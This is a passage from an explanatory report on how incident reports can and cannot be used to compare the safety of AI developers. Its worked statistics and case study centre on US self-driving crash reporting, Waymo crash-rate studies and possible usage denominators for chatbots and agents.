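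Two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as Kochanek and colleagues warn. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) describes a more direct test, which takes the total number of events as given and examines how they are divided. If the two hazards were equal, each company's share of the reports should match its share of the exposure, after allowing for capture. A has 10 million hours at 90% capture, equivalent to 9 million fully monitored hours. B has the equivalent of 0.4 million, which is 4.3% of the total. With equal hazards, B would get two or more of 20 reports about 21% of the time by chance, so two reports are weak evidence that B's hazard is higher.

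### How many incidents does it take?

The same test shows how much data a comparison needs. Suppose two developers have equal exposure and equal capture. If their hazards are equal, each will receive half of the reports on average. If one hazard is double the other, the developer with the higher hazard will receive two-thirds on average. The comparison therefore needs enough reports to distinguish a share of 1/2 from a share of 2/3.

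Two conventions fix the standard of proof. The test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when the hazards are equal (5% significance, which corresponds to 1.96 standard errors), and it should detect a doubled hazard 80% of the time (80% power, which corresponds to 0.84). The total number of reports required is then approximately

*n* = [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² ≈ 68

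That means about 23 reports for one developer and 45 for the other. An exact calculation, which allows for reports coming in whole numbers, asks for a few more. Medical researchers plan trials in this way. For example, *A prospective randomised cross-over study of the effect of insulin analogues* set its size by the total number of episodes of severe low blood sugar it would need to observe, and it wanted to be able to detect a reduction of 15%. Smaller differences need far more events:

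| Difference between the two hazards | Worse developer's expected share | Total reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| One is three times the other | 75% | 29 |
| One is twice the other | 67% | 68 |
| One is one and a half times the other | 60% | 194 |
| One is 15% lower than the other | 54% | about 1,200 |

Unequal exposure increases the number of reports needed. With A's and B's hours, and equal capture, it would take about 87 reports to detect that the smaller company's hazard was double the larger one's. Low capture also means that more people are harmed before enough reports accumulate. At 20% capture, 68 reports correspond to 340 incidents.

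If a developer has no incident reports after *n* hours of use, the *rule of three* puts the incident rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is because an average of 3 events produces a count of zero about 5% of the time (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Three million hours without an incident would therefore put the rate below 1 per million hours, provided that someone would have noticed any incident. If only 20% of incidents are captured, the limit rises to 5 per million hours. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises checking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

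Incident reports cannot realistically be used to rank companies by how often their agents cause catastrophes. If one company's agent caused a disaster once per billion hours and another's caused it twice, telling them apart would take about 23 billion hours of use at each company and 68 disasters in total. Someone would surely have shut both agents down long before then. Showing that the rate is below one per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a disaster, all on equally dangerous systems.

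Comparing two clean records doesn't help either. If neither A nor B has had a disaster, the rule of three puts A's rate below 0.3 per million hours and B's below 1.5. B's limit is higher only because its agent is used less. A single catastrophe is still ample reason to look for a defect, but a record of one disaster or none isn't enough to rank the developers.

### Adjusting for case mix

Alder and Birch, the invented chatbots that give advice on children's medicines, showed how different users can reverse a ranking. Suppose an audit has found every incident, so that capture is no longer a problem. The counts behind their rates are then:

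| | Alder: conversations | Alder: incidents | Alder: per million | Birch: conversations | Birch: incidents | Birch: per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 18 million | 396 | 22 | 0.4 million | 16 | 40 |
| Nurses | 2 million | 4 | 2 | 1.6 million | 4 | 2.5 |
| Everyone | 20 million | 400 | 20 | 2 million | 20 | 10 |

Statisticians call this reversal, in which Birch has the lower overall rate but the higher rate in each group, Simpson's paradox.

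*Direct standardisation* removes this effect by asking what each overall rate would be if both chatbots had the same users. The evaluator chooses a standard population, multiplies the rate in each group by that group's share of the standard, and adds up the results. With a standard of half parents and half nurses,

Alder: (0.5 × 22) + (0.5 × 2) = 12 per million

Birch: (0.5 × 40) + (0.5 × 2.5) = 21.25 per million

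Health statisticians use this method to compare death rates between populations of different ages. In a worked example from Kochanek and colleagues, Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander women had a death rate of 638.7 per 100,000. Reweighting eleven age groups to match the US population of 2000 raised the rate to 655.4, because relatively few of these women were over 75. That change is small, but the same adjustment reverses the ranking of Alder and Birch.

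An evaluator can only adjust for recorded differences, and a chatbot company may not know which of its users are nurses. Dividing the data into groups also leaves fewer incidents in each. The nurses' rates of 2 and 2.5 are each based on four incidents, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Dividing the data further, such as by the child's age or the type of medicine, would in principle make the comparison fairer, but it would also make the rates noisier.

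The choice of standard population can also change the result. Alder has the lower standardized rate under any mix of parents and nurses, because its rate is lower in both groups. But if Birch's rate among nurses were 1 rather than 2.5, Alder would have the lower standardized rate only if parents made up more than about 5% of the standard population. Neither choice of standard would be wrong, so a hospital should look at the nurses' figures and a family at the parents'. Hammad and colleagues likewise recommend reporting each group's result when a drug's effects differ between groups.

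An evaluator can also adjust for too much. Hammad and colleagues give the example of a drug that raises blood pressure and so causes heart attacks. An analyst who adjusted for blood pressure would remove part of the drug's harm from the comparison. Similarly, if one chatbot's design keeps people talking for hours and long conversations are more dangerous, an evaluator who adjusted for length would leave out harm that the design causes. Evaluators should adjust for differences that users bring with them, but not for those that the product creates.

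A good reputation can bias a comparison. Doctors may steer patients with weak kidneys away from drugs known to cause kidney damage and towards a safer alternative, which then appears to cause kidney failure. If hospitals gave their hardest cases to the AI system they trusted most, that system could have the highest incident rate.

### Counting the same things

Developers must also use the same threshold for what counts as an incident. *Patient safety indicators for England from hospital administrative data* cites reviews of case notes whose estimates of the share of hospital patients who suffer an adverse event range from 4% to 16%, and notes that such findings depend on the threshold for including events. The threshold can also change which developer ranks as safer. If A's agent causes 100 minor incidents and one severe one per million hours, and B's causes 20 minor and five severe, A ranks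 worse if all incidents count but better if only severe ones do. An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold before seeing the results.

Incidents also have to be graded on the same severity scale, preferably by the same people. In the English hospital system, whoever files a report also grades the harm. Howell and colleagues found that the odds that a report concerned a death were about three times as high when a clinician filed it as when other staff did. A hospital where doctors file most of the reports could therefore look more lethal than one where pharmacists do. If graders at two AI companies make random mistakes equally often, the companies will usually look more alike than they are. If one company's graders are consistently more lenient, the error favours that company.

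A fair comparison also needs a rule for counting repeated events. Mengesha and colleagues report that the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, can list one incident as separate entries if articles about it appear more than four days apart. They also found single entries covering hundreds of instances of harm in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers build mostly from news stories. An evaluator should merge duplicate reports but count each separate harm.

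Harms with a shared cause violate the Poisson interval's assumption that incidents are independent. Suppose that A's 18 reports came from three faulty updates, each of which caused six incidents before A withdrew it. The evaluator has then observed only three independent events. The interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, and multiplying by six gives 3.7 to 53 reports, which is much wider than the 10.7 to 28.4 calculated earlier. Software faults reach every copy of a release at once, so clusters like these are likely to be common in AI, and intervals that ignore them will be too narrow.

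Because of updates, a year's figures may also not match any single version of a system. A's hazard of 2 per million hours could be the average of 8 million hours on an old version with a hazard of 2.4 and 2 million on a new one with a hazard of 0.4. A customer choosing an agent today cares only about the new version. But that version would cause less than one incident on average in 2 million hours, and even if none were recorded, with 90% of incidents captured, the data would only show that its hazard is below about 1.7. So a developer that improves its product often may never collect enough incidents on one version to show the improvement.

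The last requirement is a sound estimate of the baseline, which is how much harm would have happened anyway. This matters most when nobody can tell which events the AI caused. For example, an evaluator might count every hospital admission that follows a chatbot conversation about medicines. If 10 admissions per million conversations would have happened anyway, and one chatbot adds 1 while another adds 2, their totals are 11 and 12. The second looks only 9% worse, although it causes twice as much harm. Subtracting an accurate baseline would recover the true ratio, but if the evaluator estimated the baseline at 10.8, the second chatbot would appear to cause six times as much harm as the first.

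Hammad and colleagues advise taking the baseline from people similar to the drug's users, so that analysts compare a diabetes drug with rates among diabetics. They also caution against comparing reported events with a baseline from a different source, because under-reporting and publicity affect the reports and may not affect the baseline. Comparisons of self-driving cars with human drivers have the same problem, because human drivers don't report all of their minor crashes.

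### Comparing a developer with its own past

Some of these problems shrink in a comparison of two periods at one company. If B captures 20% of its incidents in both years, the capture rate cancels out. A fall in B's reported rate from 1.0 to 0.5 then means that the hazard has halved, even if nobody knows the capture rate. Trends are therefore easier to estimate than rankings, as long as the bias is constant.

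The share of incidents that gets reported often changes, so a reported rate can rise even as the hazard falls. Suppose that B halves its hazard from 5 to 2.5 and in the same year adds a button for reporting problems, which raises capture from 20% to 60%. Its reported rate rises from 1.0 to 1.5. Reporting also grew in England, where acute hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports from 2003 to 2005 and more than a million in 2013 alone. Howell and colleagues attribute the growth to wider use of the reporting system and greater willingness to report, not to hospitals becoming more dangerous.

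News coverage of incidents also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes two opposing trends. Public interest in AI brings more incidents to light, which would make AI seem to grow more dangerous, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy, which would make AI seem to grow safer.

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, an increase of about two-thirds. But they also estimate that conversations in which users sought support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which chatbots responded this way fell from 60% to about 33%.

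Mengesha and colleagues base their estimate on OpenAI's published figures for its own models, which they apply to every chatbot. OpenAI's share of users dropped from around 80% to around 60% over the same period, so any error from applying its figures to other chatbots grew. Their simulation gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and a 32% probability that the data are inconclusive, so the decline in harm per use is more likely than not but far from established.

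A fair comparison over time also needs enough incidents to distinguish a trend from chance. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that media-reported incidents involving self-driving vehicles stayed flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The *p*-value for that fall was 0.27, so chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about a quarter of the time.

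### Conditions for a fair comparison

An evaluator can apply the following ten conditions to any dataset or reporting scheme that someone proposes to use for ranking developers.

1. The comparison names one kind of harm and one kind of use, and makes no claim about safety beyond them.
2. Exposure counts the occasions on which that harm could have occurred, and every developer measures it in the same way.
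3. Capture is equal across developers, or an independent source provides an estimate for each of them.
4. Every developer reports under the same threshold, which the evaluator fixed before seeing the results.
5. The same people grade severity on one scale, or different graders have shown that they agree.
6. One rule covers duplicates and repeated events, and the margin of error allows for incidents with a shared cause.
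7. Each incident and each unit of exposure belongs to an identified system version, and the comparison covers versions that people still use.
8. Users, tasks and conditions are similar, or the evaluator has adjusted for them without adjusting for risks that the product itself creates.
9. Where some of the harm would have happened anyway, a baseline from the same population and with similar capture shows how much.
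10. There are enough incidents to distinguish the difference from chance, which for a doubled hazard means about 68 reports in total even when exposure and capture are equal.

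## What happened when crash reports were used to compare self-driving systems?

Self-driving cars are the best test so far of whether incident reports can support a fair comparison. A crash is easier to recognise than bad advice from a chatbot, miles driven are an obvious measure of exposure, and companies in the US have filed thousands of crash reports under one federal rule since 2021. Researchers have used those reports to show that Waymo has fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, but they haven't been able to rank Waymo against its rivals, largely because no other company publishes enough mileage data.

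### What companies have to report

The federal rule, NHTSA's Standing General Order, covers two technologies. An *automated driving system*, such as Waymo's, does all the driving under set conditions. *Level 2 driver assistance*, such as Ford's BlueCruise, steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises.

The original version of NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) relies on a federal law that lets the agency require anyone to file reports. The agency said it wanted to check that manufacturers were keeping their vehicles free of dangerous defects or recalling the defective ones. It cited a 1977 court ruling that the law is meant to prevent injuries from defects.

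A crash is defined broadly as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for instance if its braking contributes to a collision between two other vehicles. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before it. An allegation in a news story or a lawsuit is enough to require a report, even if the company hasn't verified it. These rules leave companies little room to argue that an event doesn't count, which helps an agency looking for faults. But the duty to report begins only when the company hears of the crash.

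NHTSA has amended the order three times. The third amendment, in force since 16 June 2025, made the largest changes to what the counts mean:

| | As issued in 2021 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Serious crashes, automated driving | Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, tow-away, or involvement of a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except that the vehicle must have struck the vulnerable road user |
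| Serious crashes, Level 2 | The same as for automated driving | As for automated driving, but without tow-aways |
| Less serious crashes, automated driving only | Every crash, monthly | Monthly, if damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| Crashes known to several companies | Each files a report | One files, unless another has different information |

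NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) says the agency kept the kinds of report that had most informed its safety reviews. Staff often did not follow up for several days, so a one-day deadline helped them little. Duplicate reports sometimes confused them.

Because of the amendment, a company's counts from before and after June 2025 cover different sets of crashes. If another car bumped a stationary robotaxi and did $500 of damage, the robotaxi company had to report it in May 2025 but not in July. A drop in the company's reports that summer could therefore have come from the new threshold alone.

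### Why NHTSA warned against ranking manufacturers

The first data NHTSA released, in 2022, listed 130 crashes involving automated driving systems, one of which caused serious injuries. The data came with a warning against comparing manufacturers, partly because they differ in *telematics*, the wireless link through which a car sends data to its maker. A manufacturer with good telematics can learn of a crash almost immediately, while one without it may have to wait for a customer to complain and may report fewer crashes for that reason alone.

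The problem is worst for Level 2. A robotaxi company usually monitors its own fleet, but most Level 2 cars belong to private owners. According to NHTSA's guide to the data, a manufacturer may never find out about a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and even then the owner may not mention that the system was on. So in a comparison between Level 2 and fully automated cars, the share of crashes reported would also differ.

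Many reports are also incomplete, because companies file them before they know the details. A company that learns more must send an update, but it doesn't have to seek out more information. It can also ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without the first two, an outsider cannot tell which software was driving or adjust for how difficult the driving was.

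Finally, the reports don't include fleet sizes or miles driven. Even if they included mileage, a ranking of Level 2 systems would favour the manufacturers that hear about the fewest crashes.

### How Ford missed two fatal crashes

Two fatal crashes in 2024 showed that a manufacturer can take weeks to learn of a crash involving its own driving system. On 24 February, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in San Antonio hit a stationary car at about 75 mph and killed its driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E in Philadelphia hit a stopped car at about 72 mph, in a collision that killed two people. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering both cars in hands-free mode, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. According to the consumer group Consumer Reports (2026), Ford learned of the first crash two weeks later from a social media post. It learned of the second a month after it happened, when NTSB investigators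 contacted the company.

Ford was collecting data from both cars at the time. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes a telematics programme that recorded speed, acceleration and whether BlueCruise was on. The programme's records of the San Antonio trip stop about five and a half minutes before the crash, and it recorded nothing of the Philadelphia trip. A second programme, which logged where drivers were looking, recorded data from the Philadelphia car until 23 seconds before impact. Ford had built these programmes to evaluate its system, and neither transmitted direct signs of a crash, such as an air bag deploying.

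From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports under the order. It listed drivers or their representatives as the source of 16. It listed telematics as the source of only two, and in one of those the driver had also reported the crash. For 11 others, the database does not show how Ford learned of the crash.

Ford's total works out at about eight reports a year. NHTSA expects Level 2 manufacturers to file an average of 86 a year each, though it expects large differences between them. Ford's low figure could mean that BlueCruise is unusually safe, that people drive few miles with it, or that Ford never hears about most of its crashes, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. The NTSB found that the number of reports and their sources differed between manufacturers, and concluded that NHTSA's data on such crashes are probably not comprehensive.

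NTSB investigators needed only the same two crashes to find faults in BlueCruise. They found that a brief glance at the road reset the system's distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without triggering an alert, and that the driver-facing camera could not tell whether the driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Earlier notice would have let Ford start work on both weaknesses sooner.

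### From 1,692 records to one crash rate

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most thorough independent attempt to calculate a crash rate from these reports. The study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund. It compares crashes per mile for Level 4 vehicles, which need no human driver within their set conditions, with those for human drivers in the same areas. It uses reports from July 2021 to December 2024, before the new thresholds took effect.

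Most of the work consisted of deciding which reports to leave out:

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Records in the federal data | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after merging duplicates and updates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation in use and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
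| Of these, crashes with no human driver in the Waymo vehicle | 64 |

Duplicate reports were common because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise both reported each Cruise crash, and Waymo's contractor filed a second report on crashes involving its test drivers. About a quarter of the 977 incidents were then excluded because they happened off public roads, a human was driving, or no real crash had occurred, as when a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

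Companies had to report even the lightest contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police, including about a third of those that cause injury. To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that 78% of the 736 crashes were too minor to report to the police. IIHS (2026) gave NHTSA this figure in April, along with the 25% of incidents it had excluded earlier, as evidence that the order's data needed improving.

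The last data needed for the comparison were the miles driven. Waymo had published its driverless miles by city and year, about 50 million in all, and the miles for human drivers came from federal statistics. Both sets of figures exclude motorways.

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human drivers' crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
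| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. We can learn almost nothing from the Austin figure, because it is based on two crashes and its Poisson interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles.

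Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than the human drivers in the study did, and the human crash rate is much lower there than in Phoenix. Direct standardisation can remove this difference in where the miles were driven. If the human drivers had spread their miles across the four cities as Waymo did, their overall crash rate would have been 3.84, and Waymo's would still have been 67% lower.

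### How far can one trust the result?

The answer depends far more on the judgement about which crashes people report. Driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 372 of the 736 crashes. Dividing all 372 by 50 million miles gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly double the human rate. Anyone who compared these rates without accounting for which crashes people report would have concluded that Waymo's cars were much more dangerous than human drivers.

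The exact percentage depends heavily on how Teoh and colleagues judged which crashes a person would report. They counted 64 of the 372, but marked 39 of those only as "maybe". Using just the 25 they were sure of, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human one. For the two rates to be equal, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to be reportable, which would mean Teoh and colleagues had missed more than two-thirds of them.

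Differences in driving conditions are harder to rule out. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo did more of its driving on slow streets, but mileage by speed limit isn't available for either group, so nobody can adjust for the difference. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other places where Waymo was not operating.

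Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, but about half of its vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Avoiding injuries because a car is empty is a real benefit, but it doesn't show that the software drives better.

There is not yet enough data to compare death rates. Waymo's cars were in no fatal crashes during the study period. Human drivers would be expected to have about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so a system exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of the same record.

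The study also can't be used to rank companies. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported, against Waymo's 64, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can say whose rate was higher. Teoh and colleagues found that 35% of all Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report, against 18% of Waymo's. That percentage also depends on how many minor crashes each company had, so Cruise's could be higher even if it had fewer serious crashes per mile.

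### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers have published similar comparisons in scientific journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the federal reports and built their human benchmarks from police-reported crashes and state mileage data. They matched vehicle types, road types and locations, and divided crashes into eleven types.

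Comparisons with human drivers accounted for unreported human crashes in two ways. One was to add an estimate of those crashes to the human total, which assumes that the unreported crashes resemble the minor ones Waymo has to report. The other was to compare only crashes with severe outcomes, such as a serious injury or an air bag deployment, which people are more likely to report. That makes the comparison fairer but leaves far fewer crashes to count.

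An earlier Waymo study, covering 7.1 million miles, found a crash rate 55% below the human benchmark. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports a larger reduction of 91% for serious crashes. These percentages cover different kinds of crash over different distances, so the difference between them does not show that Waymo improved.

Teoh and colleagues regard their results as consistent with Waymo's. The agreement is reassuring about the method because the two teams handled unreported crashes differently. But it is limited confirmation, because IIHS took its Waymo mileage from the 2025 Waymo paper and both teams relied on Waymo's crash reports. Slotkin, a physician quoted by eWeek who favours driverless cars, wants independent verification of the data and a requirement to report miles. Even so, Waymo's crash rate would match the human rate only if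 its cars had driven about 16 million miles instead of 50 million.

Critics can also question the benchmark, because the average for human drivers includes drunk, distracted and aggressive ones. A system can beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare a system with either the average driver or a careful one. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis may care most about the drivers they would replace, while an engineer may want to know how well the car could have driven.

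A low crash rate does not rule out a serious defect. Waymo's cars could pass stopped school buses for weeks without raising the company's crash rate, because nobody was hit.

### The 2026 dispute over renewing the order

NHTSA needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget to keep collecting the reports. In March 2026 it asked for comments on a three-year renewal and received fourteen. Most supported renewal, but commenters disagreed about what the data should be used for.

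IIHS wanted data that could be used both to find defects and to compare safety. It asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location from every fleet, keep one up-to-date record per crash, and stop companies from redacting whole narratives. It suggested setting the main reporting threshold close to the level at which human drivers report crashes to police, and letting companies file minor crashes on a shorter form if investigators still wanted them for finding defects.

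In its *Public Comments* (2026), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main industry group, argued that the data lack context and do not meet the standard for "valid statistical comparison". It wanted NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting. About half of new vehicles in the 2025 model year offered a form of Level 2, and manufacturers must check whether each crash they hear of qualifies for reporting. The group also proposed cutting the 30-second window to five seconds, in line with European rules.

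The Alliance was right about comparison, but the reports are meant to find defects, so that is a poor reason to stop collecting them. The BlueCruise investigation found faults from two crashes without using a crash rate. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency's reply to the comments, likewise notes that Level 2 reports have informed many investigations. NHTSA also kept the 30-second window to allow for confusion when control passes between car and driver.

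Consumer Reports proposed requiring any manufacturer with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles to use that ability to identify and report crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice and stressed that it already covers information from any source. That definition doesn't solve the problem the two Ford crashes exposed, because Ford received no information about them from any source until weeks later.

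The most ambitious proposal came from Marsh (2026), the head of Robo Shepherd. In *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01*, he proposed that NHTSA publish the number of miles each company drives per safety incident. He would divide driving into four classes of road and three of weather and light, so that an airport shuttle on a fixed route would not be compared with a robotaxi in heavy snow. He would also count only incidents that the driving system contributed to, failed to prevent or could have mitigated.

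The scheme would address exposure and part of case mix, but it would need far more crashes than most companies have. Waymo's 64 crashes, spread evenly over twelve classes, would come to about five per class. Someone would also have to decide whether the system could have prevented each crash, and a company judging its own crashes would have a conflict of interest.

NHTSA rejected scorecards. It described the order as "an early-warning mechanism" and said it is not currently designed to support "apples-to-apples" comparison. It said that requiring mileage data would change the order's focus and increase the burden on companies, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. The agency also declined to require reports of near misses, detailed classes of driving conditions, or outside verification, which it said would delay reports.

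The objection to reporting mileage seems weak for robotaxi fleets. NHTSA acknowledged in 2022 that companies have this information, and a monthly total for each city should take little work compared with the thousands of crash reports the agency expects each year, which take about two hours each. The objection is stronger for Level 2 systems, because the relevant figure is miles driven with the system on, and some manufacturers may have no reliable way to collect it from privately owned cars.

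In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form and submitted it for a three-year extension. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which could reopen the argument. The Office of Management and Budget also lists a separate rulemaking to find ways to assess automated driving, including metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. That rulemaking may be better suited to comparing systems than an order designed to find defects.

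### Who collects the miles?

As of late 2026, the Standing General Order still doesn't require companies to report mileage, and the national comparison with human drivers depends on figures that Waymo chose to publish. So self-driving cars have a denominator problem too, although people sometimes cite them as the AI product without one, on the grounds that regulators know how far the cars have driven.

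California has collected mileage data on self-driving cars for years, but the data cover only some of the miles driven. Under rules from 2018, companies with permits to test self-driving cars had to report each year how far the cars had driven in autonomous mode. They also reported *disengagements*, when the system failed or a human had to take over for safety. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025, of which 4.2 million were driverless.

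The mileage reports covered test driving but left out driving under deployment permits, which companies need to charge passengers. They therefore missed most of the commercial service. Waymo, which has a deployment permit, drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and September 2025. Dividing all of a company's crashes in the state by its test miles would greatly overstate its crash rate.

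California changed its rules on 28 April 2026. Companies must now report total miles under both kinds of permit, although some provisions take effect in stages, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). They must also report crashes under both permits in the federal format, even if the federal government drops its own requirement.

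The new rules replace disengagement reports with data that include system failures and cases in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it. The department previously learned of such stops only from social media and the news. For each stop, companies must state how long the car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. These details should help engineers find faults, and evaluators can use the mileage to calculate incident rates.

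California could therefore become the first place where outsiders can calculate crash rates for several companies from mandatory data, but reliable comparisons will take time. If Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles and a rival had twice as many, each company would have to drive about 18 million miles for the two to produce the combined 68 crashes needed to detect the difference reliably. In the last year of test reports, California's permit holders together drove half that distance.

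## What could serve as the denominator for chatbots and AI agents?

California can ask every robotaxi company for the miles it drives because a mile means much the same thing in any car. Chatbots and AI agents have no such unit. In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls this lack of a denominator the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. Adoption rates don't solve it because they don't measure how much a technology is used. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but according to Santoro, nobody knows how many hiring decisions AI shapes.

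### Seven candidates

| Denominator | What it measures | Who holds the data | Which developer it flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People reached in a week or month | The company that runs the app | One with many occasional users |
| Conversations | Separate sessions of use | The company that runs the app | One whose users start a new chat for every question |
| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Whoever runs the model, often the developer or a cloud company | One whose models write a lot to do a little |
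| Completed tasks | Jobs finished | The customer, who knows whether the job was really done | One whose agents get small, easy jobs |
| Hours of agent activity | Running time | Whoever runs the agent | One whose agents are slow |
| Actions with real-world effect | Payments, sent emails, deleted files | The customer and the outside services involved | One whose agents take many trivial actions |
| Opportunities for a given harm | Occasions on which that harm could have occurred | Usually nobody, until someone searches the records for them | One that counts harmless occasions as risky |

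A count of users gives the same weight to a person who asks for one recipe and a person who talks to a chatbot all night. It is also easy to mistake for a count of conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Out of 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people, each of whom may have several such conversations. A news report, heise's *ChatGPT*, misreported the figure as 0.15% of weekly conversations and arrived at 1.2 million conversations. OpenAI did not publish a share of conversations. It published a share of messages, 0.05%, but that figure also includes implicit signs, so the share of users can't be converted into it.

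Developers usually charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text, so they should have good records of token use. But a token doesn't represent the same amount of use across providers and models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that providers count tokens differently and that reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a marginal gain in performance. A developer could halve its incidents per token by releasing a model that writes twice as much before giving the same answer.

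Hours have the opposite problem, because they make faster agents look less safe. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before stopping. It notes that a more capable model might finish the same work sooner, and that helper agents working in parallel also shorten the time. Either change would raise the number of incidents per hour even if the agent made no more mistakes per job. "Hours" can also mean either the time a person spends using the tool or the time the agent spends working. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but for much of that time the person may be reading or typing while the agent is idle.

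The number of actions depends on which ones count. In the same study of autonomy, Anthropic examined nearly a million *tool calls*, the individual steps in which an agent runs code, searches a file or contacts another service. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If most serious harm comes from irreversible actions, almost all the tool calls in the denominator could not have caused it. Counting only actions with real-world effects would be better, but Anthropic can't always recognise them. For example, it couldn't tell whether the financial trades its model ordered were real or simulated.

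Suppose that two invented agents, Cedar and Elm, pay suppliers' invoices for businesses:

| | Cedar | Elm | Which looks safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to the wrong account | 40 | 20 | |
| Invoices paid | 1 million | 1 million | |
| Tool calls | 20 million | 5 million | |
| Wrong payments per million invoices | 40 | 20 | Elm |
| Wrong payments per million tool calls | 2 | 4 | Cedar |

Cedar has the lower rate per tool call only because it makes 20 tool calls to pay an invoice and Elm makes five. Customers gain nothing from the extra calls, so invoices seem the better denominator, although a rate per invoice can still make the safer agent look worse if fraudsters target its customers more. For example, if every wrong payment went to a fraudster who had sent a forged invoice, and Cedar's customers received 30,000 forgeries while Elm's received 10,000, then Cedar paid 1.3 of every thousand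 forgeries and Elm paid 2. Cedar would be the safer agent for this kind of fraud, despite its worse rate per invoice.

The choice of denominator affects trends as well as rankings. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* divides an index of AI incidents, which grew about 3.8-fold from 2023 to 2025, by an index that averages several measures of use. Dropping Gemini's monthly users from that average gives 15-fold growth in use, and incidents per unit of use fall to 25% of their 2023 level. Dropping ChatGPT's weekly users instead gives 34-fold growth, and the ratio falls to 11%. The ratio falls in both cases, but the difference would matter to an insurer setting a price.

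### Three denominators for medical AI

Although hospitals already record harm to patients and document clinical decisions, Santoro thinks medicine is the hardest case because AI enters a patient's care at several levels at once. Santoro considers three possible denominators.

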